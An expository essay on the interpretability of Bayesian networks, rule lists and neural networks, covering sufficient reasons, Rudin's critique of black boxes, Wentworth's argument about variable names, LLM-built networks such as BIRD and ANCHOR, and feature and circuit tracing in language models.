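Shih and colleagues extended this conversion, which they call compiling, to some classifiers with unobserved variables, and used the diagrams to find sufficient reasons. In one test, a naive Bayes program predicted the party of members of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes, with 91% accuracy. The diagram covered all 65,536 possible voting records with only 630 nodes. The reasons were less compact, with 506 across the program's decisions and at least nine votes in each. The decision about one Republican had 30 sufficient reasons, two of which contained nine votes.

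For the same man, Shih and colleagues also looked for the fewest yes votes that would keep him classified as a Republican if all his other votes were no. Three were enough, and one such set was his votes on physicians' fees, aid to El Salvador and crime. Three votes are much easier to remember than nine, but this explanation leaves out the no votes it depends on.

Compiling can take a very long time. Shih and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even for naive Bayes, so probably no method is fast for every classifier. When Marques-Silva and colleagues tried the existing compiler on their 37 classifiers, it finished only nine within the limits of two hours and 32 gigabytes of memory.

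*Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Zhang and Darwiche, 2026) eases this limit with a method that compiles networks of any structure into logical formulas. The method looks for a few variables that separate the findings already considered from the rest. If a rival diagnosis is at least as probable as the one under consideration for every combination of values of those variables, the remaining findings can't change that, so the program skips them. The new method solved 492 of 554 test problems with up to 30 findings, and the previous one solved 166, with a limit of four hours per problem. On one problem with 22 findings and about 4.2 million possible cases, the new method took 30 seconds instead of nearly seven hours.

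The method also handles more than two diagnoses, which earlier compilers for Bayesian networks could not. In an invented example, a patient with high blood pressure, a normal heart rate and a positive CT scan is diagnosed with disease type 2. One sufficient reason is his high blood pressure together with the positive scan. Another, more general one is that his blood pressure is not normal and his heart rate is not low. The program can also list the smallest changes that would have led to a different diagnosis, and in this case normal blood pressure alone would have been enough.

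The formula for the problem with 22 findings has 2,453 nodes, so it would be no easier to read than the network. But a program can search the formula and give a doctor reasons that are certain to hold for a particular patient.

### Learning a short list of rules

One can also avoid the conversion by building the model from rules in the first place. In *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015) use probability to choose the rules, then let a single rule decide each case. They call the result a Bayesian rule list.

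They tested it on 12,586 American patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. Of these, 1,786 had a stroke within a year of the diagnosis. The data covered 4,146 drugs and medical conditions, as well as age and sex. The program first collected about 2,200 possible conditions for rules, each with at most two parts and true of at least 10% of the patients. It then searched for a good list by repeatedly adding, removing or moving a rule at random. Its prior favoured short lists with simple conditions, and the data favoured lists that separated patients with different risks. One of the resulting lists was:

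| Step | Condition | Risk of stroke within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paralysis of one side of the body, and over 60 | 58.9% |
| 2 | Otherwise, cerebrovascular disorder (a sign of an earlier stroke) | 47.8% |
| 3 | Otherwise, transient ischaemic attack ("mini-stroke") | 23.8% |
| 4 | Otherwise, blocked or narrowed carotid artery without tissue death | 15.8% |
| 5 | Otherwise, altered consciousness, and over 60 | 16.0% |
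| 6 | Otherwise, 70 or younger | 4.6% |
| 7 | Everyone else | 8.7% |

A doctor goes down the list and stops at the first condition that fits. The percentage given there is close to the share who had a stroke among the training patients who stopped at that condition. Because the list doesn't add up evidence, it can't count overlapping evidence twice, but it also can't let separate pieces of evidence accumulate. A patient with both a narrowed carotid artery and altered consciousness gets a stroke risk of 15.8%, the same as a patient with only the narrowed artery.

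The list is easy to read as a whole, but its rules aren't modular in Heckerman and Horvitz's sense. The 23.8% in step 3 applies only to patients who didn't stop at step 1 or 2, so a doctor would be wrong to quote it for everyone who has had a mini-stroke. If somebody deleted step 2, the program would have to recalculate the later percentages.

Letham and colleagues measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who had a stroke than to a random patient who didn't. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. CHADS₂ and CHA₂DS₂-VASc are checklists that doctors already use, with one or two points for each risk factor.

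| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| CHA₂DS₂-VASc | 0.677 |
| CHADS₂ | 0.721 |
| Single rule list | 0.756 |
| Logistic regression | 0.767 |
| Random forest | 0.774 |
| Average over many rule lists | 0.775 |

The rule list did better than the doctors' checklists, although it had the advantage of learning from the same database that supplied the test patients. Averaging the predictions of many lists was slightly more accurate, but Letham and colleagues concede that the result is "no longer interpretable". A patient's risk would be a weighted sum over many lists, and no single rule would account for it.

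### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that for decisions such as parole or medical treatment, people should use models they can read rather than opaque models explained afterwards. The usual way to explain an opaque model is to fit a simpler one to its outputs. If the simpler model always agreed with the original, it could replace the original. If it agrees 90% of the time, it misrepresents one decision in ten, and the people affected can't tell which.

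This objection doesn't apply to sufficient reasons, because a program derives them from the classifier's actual decisions and they hold without exception. But there may be thousands of them, and Rudin wants a model that a person can understand as a whole. She doesn't object to weights as such, and also recommends scoring systems with a few small whole numbers that a person can add up in their head.

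Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. She compares it with a short list of rules produced by CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the best such list. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, the two had similar error rates. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks get 1% of these wrong, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake.

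The example is weaker evidence against complicated models than it may seem. According to Rudin, experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and its documentation suggests that people could understand it if the company didn't keep it secret. The list's three rules match COMPAS, which may not be hard, but this doesn't show that they can match the best available model.

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on the same data. Being able to interpret the results helped her team find errors in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly.

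Rudin also has a theory of why simple models often do well. Many different models usually fit a limited amount of data almost equally well. She calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) recommends using interpretable models by default when outcomes are noisy, as in predicting arrests, and interpretable models have already done well on similar problems. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and simplicity is not generally compatible with having so many good models, provided that "simple" includes generalised additive models. These add up a separate curve for each feature, so they are ledgers too.

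Other researchers still find a trade-off. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for an additive model. The black box would rank about 17 more pairs in every thousand correctly, nearly the same gap as between the random forest and the rule list for strokes. The paper also turned explanations of the black box into predictors, and one based on SHAP reached 0.895. It concludes that a black box with explanations keeps its accuracy and loses little of what the interpretable model would have shown. But the AUC measures how well the explanations predict outcomes overall. It doesn't show whether the explanation of a particular defendant's case is correct, which he would want to know.

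The wider evidence on whether accuracy comes at the expense of interpretability is mixed. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were more accurate, but only by a limited amount. It also describes a study that found no direct trade-off and found that interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain. *Improving Explanations* (2026) calls the question contentious and notes that there is no objective measure of interpretability. Without one, researchers can agree on every accuracy figure and still disagree about how much interpretability is lost in exchange for the extra accuracy.

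Even a small loss of accuracy may be too much in medicine. *Data over dialogue* (2025) reports the philosopher Alex John London's view that doctors should put accuracy before interpretability where the two conflict, because patients benefit from better predictions. It also cites a citizens' jury whose members were less inclined to put interpretability above accuracy in healthcare than elsewhere. This is a good argument where there is a trade-off, but it is no reason to prefer a black box that is only as accurate as a short list of rules.

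*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) points out that building an interpretable model that matches a black box can also require a lot of specialist knowledge, so choosing one may mean more work instead of less accuracy. Rudin concedes this, and adds that many organisations lack people with the right training and that companies can't easily make money from a model anyone can copy. She thinks the effort is worth it for high-stakes decisions, because a flawed model costs more than an analyst's time.

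One of her proposals is to ban black boxes for certain decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. The weaker proposal seems easier to defend, since it doesn't assume she is right about the trade-off and would produce the figures needed to settle that question for each use.

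Her claim about accuracy is strongest for data whose features already mean something to people, such as age or the number of previous arrests. She accepts that a short list of rules about individual pixels in a photograph would make no sense. For images, she suggests neural networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of earlier pictures, such as the head or feathers of a particular bird.

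## What the names of variables contribute

Readers learn what the features in Rudin's rules mean from their names. They see "age" or "previous arrests" and assume the program has stored exactly that. But a Bayesian network would calculate the same probabilities whatever its variables were called, so some of its reputation for openness may come from the labels.

### The auditor at the bank

Bostrom and Yudkowsky expected that an auditor could find out why a bank's program rejected black applicants if the program was a Bayesian network, but perhaps not if it was a neural network. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a 2023 blog post, describes a common view that neural networks are hard to understand because they consist of huge blocks of numbers, and that developers should therefore build AI from something else. The source of the difficulty is less obvious than this view suggests. In *On the Opacity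 of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) asks which of five common properties of these networks are sufficient for each of two kinds of opacity.

Suppose the bank has 200 black applicants, of whom 160 have lived in a poor district, and 800 white applicants, of whom 80 have. The program rejects exactly the 240 people who have lived in a poor district, which is 80% of the black applicants and 10% of the white ones. The auditor reads the network and learns from an accurate variable name that former addresses decide the outcome. But the network has no variable for race, so he has to get the two rejection rates from other records, or guess them from what he knows about the city.

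He could also have examined the neural network this way. Its inputs come from the same application form and have the same names, so he could change the addresses on a few hundred forms and see which decisions changed. The programs differ in what lies between the form and the decision. He can read the Bayesian network if it has only named variables there, but the neural network has units that nobody named.

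### Wentworth's argument

In 2022 the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that this difference is mostly an illusion. His example is a small network in the style of Judea Pearl, a pioneer of Bayesian networks. The season affects the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. Anyone can follow it. Wentworth's argument that we understand it less well than we think has four steps:

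1. The calculation doesn't depend on the names. The same code could describe how the season affects a person's exercise and the temperature of his bedroom, how these affect his sleep, and how his sleep affects his work the next day.
2. Interpreting a model means connecting its parts to things in the world. Someone who finds a unit in a neural network that reliably responds to trees has interpreted that unit.
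3. A name doesn't make this connection. To find out what a variable stands for, one has to ignore its name and work out the meaning from the rest of the system.
4. This is the same problem as working out what a unit in a neural network stands for, and nobody is better at solving it for Bayesian networks.

We can confirm the first step with Holmes's alarm by calling the burglary X, the earthquake Y and the alarm Z. Given Z, the probability of X is 52.6%, and it falls back to 10% once we also learn Y. These numbers would fit equally well if X were rain, Y a sprinkler and Z a wet lawn.

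Wentworth calls the names "suggestively-named LISP tokens", after a programming language that was popular in AI research. The complaint goes back to Drew McDermott's *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), which warned that a programmer who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND is assuming what he needs to prove, and may fool himself before anyone else. McDermott's advice was to call the loop something like G0034 and see whether people can still be convinced that it understands anything. He applied the same test to stored knowledge. A program that records that happiness is a state of mind seems to know something about happiness, but the record looks much less impressive if "state of mind" is renamed G1073.

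The clinic's findings have had names of this kind all along. A doctor could use the ledger without knowing what finding A was, but he could not say whether it made medical sense for A to count so much.

Wentworth even sees an advantage in units without names, because nobody will mistake a name for knowledge of what a unit does. Few who replied to him disputed that changing the names leaves the calculation unchanged. They mostly disagreed about what it takes to interpret a model, or about whether both kinds of system have the same problem.

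### Meanings fixed in advance

Several commenters objected that the names in a hand-built network are part of the model. People chose each variable to represent a particular thing and decided how to set its value from the data. On this view, removing the names turns a model of a known process into a model of an unknown one.

*All of Alex Khripin's Comments + Replies* gives the example of a hand-written program that detects trees by looking for green pixels. It's a poor detector, but we can tell in advance that it will fail in a deciduous forest in autumn. Khripin therefore considers it interpretable, since in his view we need to understand a system mainly to know where it will go wrong. Wentworth replied that he would call it uninterpretable, because anyone who takes it for a tree detector is mistaken.

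Khripin and Wentworth can both be right, because the program's part has two possible names. Khripin's reader sees "green pixels", which is accurate in every season and describes how the part works, so the reader can predict the failure in autumn. Wentworth's reader sees only the name somebody gave the part, "tree", which is accurate only in summer. Khripin added that every system has a limited range of use, and that a detector which works only in daylight can still be perfectly usable. He thought the limits of a trained neural network are partly hidden in its training data, so it may be hard to find out why it fails to recognise a particular sequoia as a tree.

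Wentworth granted that hand-built systems do better here, but thought the comparison unfair. Nobody can hand-write a program that does everything a trained neural network does, so a Bayesian network that matched one would also have to learn its variables from data. He also pointed out that variables in large hand-written programs often stop representing what their names describe, and that many ordinary bugs are of this kind. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because a programmer who finds such a bug can compare the variable with what its author intended, and a learned unit has no intended meaning to compare it with.

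### What one can read without the names

Another reply is that it helps to know what procedure a system follows, even without knowing what its variables mean. If researchers took a neural network apart and discovered that it was carrying out Bayesian inference on a large Bayesian network, they would count this as a major advance, even if they couldn't yet say what any variable meant. Someone who uses a Bayesian network already knows that this is the procedure.

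If the variables in Holmes's network were called X, Y and Z, a reader could still learn from the procedure that X and Y are independent causes of Z, and that Y explains Z away as evidence for X. He could also predict that Z would become weaker evidence for X if Y became more common. He couldn't tell the police what to look for, but he would understand the reasoning well enough to find a mistake in it.

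Xuan, in *All of xuan's Comments + Replies*, calls this structural interpretability and distinguishes it from having informative names. Xuan works on probabilistic programming, the writing of probability models as computer programs. Such a program can learn its own variables from data and still have a readable structure, because its designers chose the building blocks. One of Xuan's examples is a 2015 model by Brenden Lake and colleagues that represents a handwritten character as a small program for producing it. Another analyses a series of measurements over time by combining parts with known mathematical roles, such as a steady trend or a repeating cycle. Someone reading the learned program can see that the series repeats without knowing what it measures.

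This seems to refute the claim that interpreting a model consists *only* in connecting its parts to the world. Still, people often need that connection. The bank's applicants want an explanation in terms of what the variables stand for, not a diagram in which X17 lowers X40.

### Whether size changes the answer

The networks discussed so far have all been small. In a later review of Wentworth's post, a reader agreed with its main point but thought the title went too far. The reader argued that a model with 5 unlabelled parameters is obviously easier to interpret than one that needs 5,000 to solve the same problem, but that if the two need a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is interpretable in any useful sense. Another reader doubted that probabilistic models would usually be so much smaller. He thought a small model is enough only if we already understand the process well, as in a physics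 experiment, or if the data are too noisy for a larger model to learn anything more.

Xuan was more hopeful about large models and pointed to large programs that engineers can read and improve although no single person understands all of them. The examples were the Unity game engine, Pixar's image-rendering program and GLEAMviz, which simulates epidemics. The AI researcher Steve Byrnes agreed that such models were better than neural networks, but worried about models that had to describe the whole world. They would need to include everything, including the colour of tyres, the etiquette of wearing white after Labor Day and hints about which inequality to try in a proof. Such a model might be a billion times more complicated than a model of handwriting, and Byrnes expected its structure to become unreadable too. He also wondered who could name in English the intuitions that the physicist Edward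 Witten uses to think about mathematics.

Even perfect names might not help much at that size. Nathan Helm-Burger imagined turning a neural network into a Bayesian network with a billion variables, each with an accurate description several paragraphs long. At one minute per description, reading them all would take a person about 1,900 years without a break. He guessed that if we needed 1,000 more units of understanding before we could trust such a model with critical decisions, the conversion would supply between 1 and 5. That estimate is an opinion expressed in numbers, but the reading time alone makes it hard to dispute.

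The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* accepts this limit and does not aim for explanations that people can understand. The researchers expect that a full explanation of a neural network may be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, so they want to write it in a formal language and invent an algorithm that uses it to make estimates. Zhang and Darwiche's compiled formulas already serve a similar purpose on a much smaller scale.

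In one exchange under Wentworth's post, the participants nearly agreed that probabilistic models that learn their variables would be somewhat easier to interpret than neural networks, but that the main problem, matching a model's parts to things in the world, would be the same for both. Such a difference of degree can matter a great deal in practice. An auditor can check a network of 20 variables in a week, but not one of 20 million.

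Variables that somebody defined beforehand also differ in kind from variables that came out of training, whichever type of system they appear in. One commenter noted that a neural network would be readable if a person had chosen the meaning of every unit and set the weights to match. A Bayesian network can also contain variables that nobody chose.

### A variable that an expert named

In the clinic, "finding A" has a definite meaning because someone chose which test a nurse should perform and which result means the finding is present. The multiplier of 6 came from patients who had taken that test. If a programmer replaced the name with a random string, the staff could recover the original name by tracing the variable back to the test.

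The name stays accurate only as long as the procedure does. Suppose the clinic buys a cheaper test kit that is positive for 60% of the ill, as before, but for 20% of the well instead of 10%. The likelihood ratio is now 3. The program still has a variable called A, still multiplies the odds by 6, and still gives a patient with only that finding a 40% chance of having the disease, when the correct figure is 25%. Nothing in the network has changed, so inspecting it won't reveal the error, however clearly its author labelled the parts. The clinic has to check the new kit on patients whose diagnosis it already knows.

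This supports Wentworth's claim that a name doesn't prove what a variable represents, but not his claim that the problem is equally hard for a neural network. The clinic knows from A's name what A is supposed to be, so it knows which patients to count and what a correct result would look like.

An expert can also name a variable that no one observes directly, like the left heart syndrome that Charniak used to connect symptoms in the lungs. Doctors have other ways of diagnosing the syndrome, so when the program gives it a high probability, they can check whether the patient has it.

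### A variable learned from data

Now suppose that the clinic has kept records of A, B and C for a very large number of patients but has lost all the diagnoses. A program could still notice that the findings are not independent. Patients with A have B more often than other patients do, for example. It could explain this by adding a latent variable, a variable that nobody observed, which divides the patients into two groups and makes the findings independent within each group. With enough records, only one such division fits:

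| | Smaller group | Larger group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients | 10% | 90% |
| Have A | 60% | 10% |
| Have B | 60% | 20% |
| Have C | 30% | 60% |

These are exactly the clinic's original figures for the ill and the well, and the program recovered all of them without seeing a diagnosis. Anyone who knows the clinic would be tempted to call the latent variable "disease".

The records don't justify the name. The table would be the same if the smaller group were people taking a certain drug, with A and B as side effects. The program also can't determine which group should count as "yes". For a patient with A and B but not C, it calculates a 77.8% chance of being in the smaller group, and because of the group's name, we read this as a 77.8% chance of being ill.

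To test the name, the clinic needs information from outside the records. It could take biopsies from patients with each of the eight combinations of findings and see whether the disease is as common as the program predicts. If the disease appears in about 78% of those with A and B but not C, in 1.2% of those with only C, and at the predicted rates for the other combinations, the name is a good one for these patients. Researchers use essentially the same method to test whether a unit in a neural network stands for trees, so here Wentworth is right that the two problems are the same. The Bayesian version is much easier only because it has one latent variable and three findings.

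Without such a test, people tend to choose names that claim too much. *The Story So Far*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a feature in a neural network that researchers took to mean "God". The post explains that, on closer inspection, such a feature might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no logical connection to God.

### Names as input

Wentworth's first step assumes that nobody uses the variables' names in the calculation. That is no longer always true, because developers now ask language models to build Bayesian networks, and language models work from words.

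Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models*, gave a language model the name, description and distribution of each variable, but no cases, and asked it to draw the arrows. They then counted how many arrows they would have to add, remove or reverse to match the true network. Hill climbing, a standard statistical method, learned from 100 cases without using the names. A graph with no arrows would need one correction for each arrow in each true network.

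| Network | Variables | Arrows in the true network | Corrections to the language model's graph | Corrections to the graph from 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 5 | 4 | 0.6 | 4 |
| Asia (lung disease) | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Child | 20 | 25 | 21.6 | 20 |
| Insurance | 27 | 52 | 35.6 | 54 |
| Alarm | 37 | 46 | 41.8 | 50 |

On four of the five networks, the names were more useful than 100 cases. On the two smallest, the language model's graph needed almost no correction. But on Alarm, its graph was only slightly closer to the truth than a graph with no arrows, and the names and arrows looked plausible enough that a reader could easily have trusted it. These networks are standard textbook examples that may have been in the language model's training data, although Zhang and colleagues report tests that they take as evidence of reasoning rather than memory.

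If someone replaced the names and descriptions with random strings, the language model would have little information for drawing the graph. Once it has drawn the graph, the calculation again does not depend on the names, but a misleading name may already have led the model to put an arrow in the wrong place.

### BIRD and ANCHOR

A language model can also invent the variables itself. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind, which they present in *BIRD*. They wanted better probabilities than a language model gives when one simply asks it for a number. Suppose a town has to choose between a footbridge and a ferry. The language model first proposes factors that might matter, such as traffic (heavy or light) and budget (large or small), and roughly estimates how likely the bridge is to be the better choice for each combination. Say it gives these figures:

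| | Large budget | Small budget |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy traffic | 90% | 60% |
| Light traffic | 50% | 10% |

Someone then adds that thousands of commuters cross the river every day. The language model classifies this as heavy traffic. The statement doesn't mention the budget, so if both budget values are equally likely, the answer is the average of 90% and 60%, or 75%. Every step is visible, and a councillor who thinks the 60% is too high can replace it and recalculate. Feng and colleagues report that BIRD's estimates were 30% better than those the language models gave directly.

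If the new information is that the river freezes every winter, it matches neither factor, so the system has nothing to calculate with. In *ANCHOR*, Qiu, Luo and colleagues (2026) say BIRD's main weakness is that a short list of factors often leads to the answer "unknown". But many factors in a longer list will overlap, and a naive Bayes calculation will count the same evidence twice.

The system ANCHOR has a language model write many sentences for and against each option and extracts the factors from them. Another program groups similar factors, and the language model names each group, for example "Economic Feasibility". When new information comes in, ANCHOR searches for the groups closest to it in meaning, and then for the closest factors within them. The language model chooses the relevant factors several times, and ANCHOR keeps those chosen often enough. Because ANCHOR represents each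 group by a weighted average of its name and its factors, renaming a group can change which evidence the system considers.

For each factor f, the language model estimates P(O₁ | f), the probability that the first option is right given that factor. ANCHOR uses this number as if it were P(f | O₁), and one minus the number as if it were P(f | O₂), so an estimate of 80% becomes a likelihood ratio of 4. This is correct if the estimate is based on the two options being equally likely at the start, which Heckerman advised having experts assume. Otherwise, ANCHOR confuses belief with change in belief, as MYCIN did. For a patient with finding A at the clinic, an accurate estimate would be 40%, which ANCHOR would turn into a ratio of 0.67 and count as evidence *against* the disease. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the substitution is an approximation and analyse how sensitive the results are to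 it.

ANCHOR builds a second model to account for overlap between factors. The language model proposes latent variables that connect the factors, and estimates how probable each one is under either option. Suppose two factors each have an estimate of 80%, and share a latent variable with a probability of 80% if the first option is right and 20% if the second is. Naive Bayes multiplies the two ratios of 4 and gives 94%. The second model accounts for the overlap and gives 76%. ANCHOR then reports a weighted average of the two results, which is 85% if the weights are equal. A reader can inspect either calculation, but needs both to explain the 85%.

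The name of a latent variable can also determine whether evidence counts for or against an option. ANCHOR reuses the language model's estimate for a factor as the probability of that factor given that the latent variable is true. Say the first option is a footbridge, the second is a ferry, and the factor is that steel prices have doubled. The language model estimates that, given this factor, the bridge has a 20% chance of being the better choice. If the latent variable is "the bridge is affordable", with a probability of 70% if the bridge is right and 30% if the ferry is, the second model gives the bridge a 38% chance. If the variable is instead named "the bridge is expensive", the language model should reverse those two estimates to 30% and 70%. Under the published formulas, doubled steel prices then make it less likely that the bridge is expensive, and the chance that the bridge is the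 better choice rises to 62%. The formulas work only if every latent variable is named so that "yes" favours the first option.

Qiu and colleagues report that ANCHOR gave far fewer "unknown" answers than earlier systems, that its probabilities were more reliable than those of a language model asked directly, and that it used less time and text than competing systems. Its estimates also agreed better with human preferences. These results concern the answers, and don't establish that the group called "Economic Feasibility" contains everything relevant to cost, or that the language model would give the same estimates if someone worded the factors differently.

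A councillor could still learn a lot from ANCHOR's factors. He can dispute "steel prices have doubled" by looking up the price of steel, but he couldn't dispute the value of an unnamed unit that way. A latent variable like "the bridge is affordable" is harder to dispute, because nobody has specified how low the cost would have to be. And he can't see why the language model wrote 20% instead of 30%, since a neural network produced that number.

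### Sentences instead of names

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a much more ambitious system called Scientist AI. It would generate theories to explain what it observes and use them to answer questions with probabilities, without pursuing goals of its own. They hope to build its theories, as far as possible, from human-readable statements that can each be true or false.

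A full statement is better than a one-word name because it's easier to tell what would make it true. "Infection" could refer to a past illness, a suspicion or a positive test, but a doctor who reads "this patient has bacteria in his spinal fluid today" knows what to look for. The doctor can then collect the cases in which the system gave such statements a probability of 80% and see whether about 80% of them were true.

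This works only for statements that somebody can check. A theory may also include statements about things no one can observe, and we would have no more reason to trust their wording than to trust the name "disease" on the clinic's latent variable. Moreover, Bengio and colleagues propose that a neural network estimate the probabilities. Its questions and answers would be readable statements, but the units connecting them would have no names.

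## Neural networks and weights without labels

The units inside Scientist AI's neural network would have no names. A single unit still isn't hard to read if its inputs have names, because it then works like the clinic's ledger. Units become difficult to read when their inputs come from other units.

### One unit with named inputs

Suppose a unit receives a 1 for each finding that is present and a 0 for each that is absent. It multiplies A by 2.60, B by 1.79 and C by −1.25, and adds the products to a fixed number, the bias, of −3.14. It then turns the total x into a probability with the logistic function:

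probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

For a patient with all three findings, the total is 0 and the probability is 50%, as in the ledger. Each weight is the ledger's entry for a finding's presence minus its entry for the finding's absence, and the bias is the ledger's total for a patient with none of the findings. A naive Bayes program and a logistic unit can therefore do the same calculation. The clinic got its numbers by counting patients, however, whereas training adjusts all of a unit's weights together, as the Glasgow group did.

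Lipton, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), disputes the common claim that linear models, which add up weighted inputs, are easier to interpret than deep networks, which have many layers. He thinks it depends on what one wants to understand. Training a linear model provably reaches a unique solution, which we can't prove for a deep network. But nobody can work through a linear model with ten thousand inputs in a reasonable time, and a small network may be easier to follow. A linear model may also need heavily processed inputs to match a deep network's accuracy, and those inputs may mean little to a reader.

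Lipton also points out that a weight can change sign when the list of inputs changes. His example is flu vaccination, for which we can invent some figures:

| | Vaccinated | Of these, caught flu | Unvaccinated | Of these, caught flu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 old people | 800 | 80 (10%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| 1,000 young people | 200 | 2 (1%) | 800 | 16 (2%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 82 (8.2%) | 1,000 | 56 (5.6%) |

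The vaccine halves the risk in both age groups. A logistic unit that includes age gives vaccination a weight of about −0.8. Without age as an input, the weight is about +0.4, because most of the vaccinated people are old. Someone who saw only the second weight would think the vaccine caused flu.

Both weights are correct, but they measure different things, and a reader can tell what each measures from the list of inputs. Lipton's objection therefore shows that one cannot read a linear model at a glance, but its weights still have meanings. He also mentions a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma, presumably because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A doctor who saw a negative weight beside the word "asthma" would know to investigate, but weights in an inner layer of a neural network have no such labels.

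### What an inner layer changes

The next network has two units between the findings and the output, and it leaves out C to keep the arithmetic short. Unit 1 adds A and B. Unit 2 subtracts B from A and, as in many networks, replaces a negative result with 0. The output multiplies unit 1's result by 2.2 and unit 2's by 0.4, adds the products to a bias of −3.7, and applies the logistic function.

| Findings present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Total | Probability of disease |
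|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | −3.7 | 2% |
| A only | 1 | 1 | −1.1 | 25% |
| B only | 1 | 0 | −1.5 | 18% |
| A and B | 2 | 0 | 0.7 | 67% |

The weight from B to unit 2 is −1. B raises the probability of disease whether or not A is present, even though the negative sign suggests that B counts against the disease. Setting this weight to 0 changes nothing for patients without A, because unit 2 is at 0 for them either way. For patients with both findings, it raises the probability from 67% to 75%. The weight therefore makes B count for slightly less when A is also present. To discover this, one has to follow the weight through unit 2 to the output and try it on different patients.

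Neither unit stands for a finding. Unit 1 has the value 1 for a patient with only A and also for a patient with only B. Determining whether A is present requires both units. It is present if units 1 and 2 have the values 1 and 1, or 2 and 0. Nobody chose this arrangement, and if training had swapped the two units along with their weights, each patient's probability would have been unchanged.

In a large network, a concept may be spread over many units, and a unit may contribute to many unrelated concepts. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, mention one proposed explanation, called superposition: an ordinary network approximates a much larger, sparsely connected one by using the same units for several of the larger network's separate parts. A weight between two such units would then be used in many calculations, so it may have no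 single meaning.

### Rules from trained networks

Researchers were trying to get rules out of neural networks long before today's language models. Stephen Gallant's MACIE, which he described in a 1993 book, drew conclusions from a network of concepts such as symptoms, diseases and treatments, and explained those conclusions with if-then rules. *An Efficient Hybrid Rule Based Inference Engine with Explanation Capability* (Hatzilygeroudis and Prentzas, 2001) describes a related program that was tried on Gallant's invented diseases.

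One of its units diagnoses "supercilliosis". It has a bias of −0.4 and weights of 3.6 for hair loss, 3.6 for swollen feet and −0.8 for red ears. Each input is 1 if the symptom is present, −1 if it is absent and 0 if nobody knows. For a patient with hair loss and neither of the other symptoms, the total is

−0.4 + 3.6 − 3.6 + 0.8 = 0.4

This is above 0, so the unit's output is that the patient has the disease. The program's explanation cites hair loss and the absence of red ears. It omits the feet because the lack of swelling counted against the diagnosis. The rule matches the unit exactly, since swollen feet would only have raised the total. It is a sufficient reason in Shih and colleagues' sense.

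Another rule in the published list recommends the drug placibin because the patient is allergic to it. This is evidently a misprint, since the calculation used the opposite value, and a reader can spot it because the input has a name. Hatzilygeroudis and Prentzas also report that the extra inner cells in networks like Gallant's produce more rules for the same conclusion. They expected the longer explanations to confuse users.

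KBANN and TREPAN, two systems from the 1990s, took different approaches to the inner layers of a trained network. KBANN turned an expert's rules into a network, so that its inner units began with names, and then trained it on examples. From the trained network, KBANN extracted rules such as "if at least two of these three conditions hold", which were readable as long as training had not moved the units far from their original roles. TREPAN built a decision tree without examining the inner units. It ran the network on many cases, including artificial ones, and fitted the tree to the network's answers. The tree agreed with the network in most cases but not all, so Rudin's objection to approximate explanations applies to it.

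### Features and circuits in language models

A language model is a large neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. No expert has named its inner units, so researchers look for features, which are patterns of activity across many units. To find them, they train a second model to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few patterns from a long list. They then name each pattern based on the texts in which it is strongest.

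Researchers have found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, for desperation and for a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, cite these examples but note that lists of features take a lot of resources to produce and that someone must interpret each feature separately. The sum of the features only approximates the layer's activity and leaves the rest unexplained. Even a complete list of well-named features would not show how they connect, just as a list of MYCIN's conditions would not show the rules that connect them.

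Circuit tracing is meant to recover the connections between features. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), researchers at Anthropic replaced parts of a model with more readable components trained to imitate them. They then graphed, for one prompt at a time, how the features affect one another and the output. For an addition prompt such as 36 + 59, one path through the graph estimates the size of the answer while another computes its last digit. Groups at several laboratories have since replicated and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such graphs.

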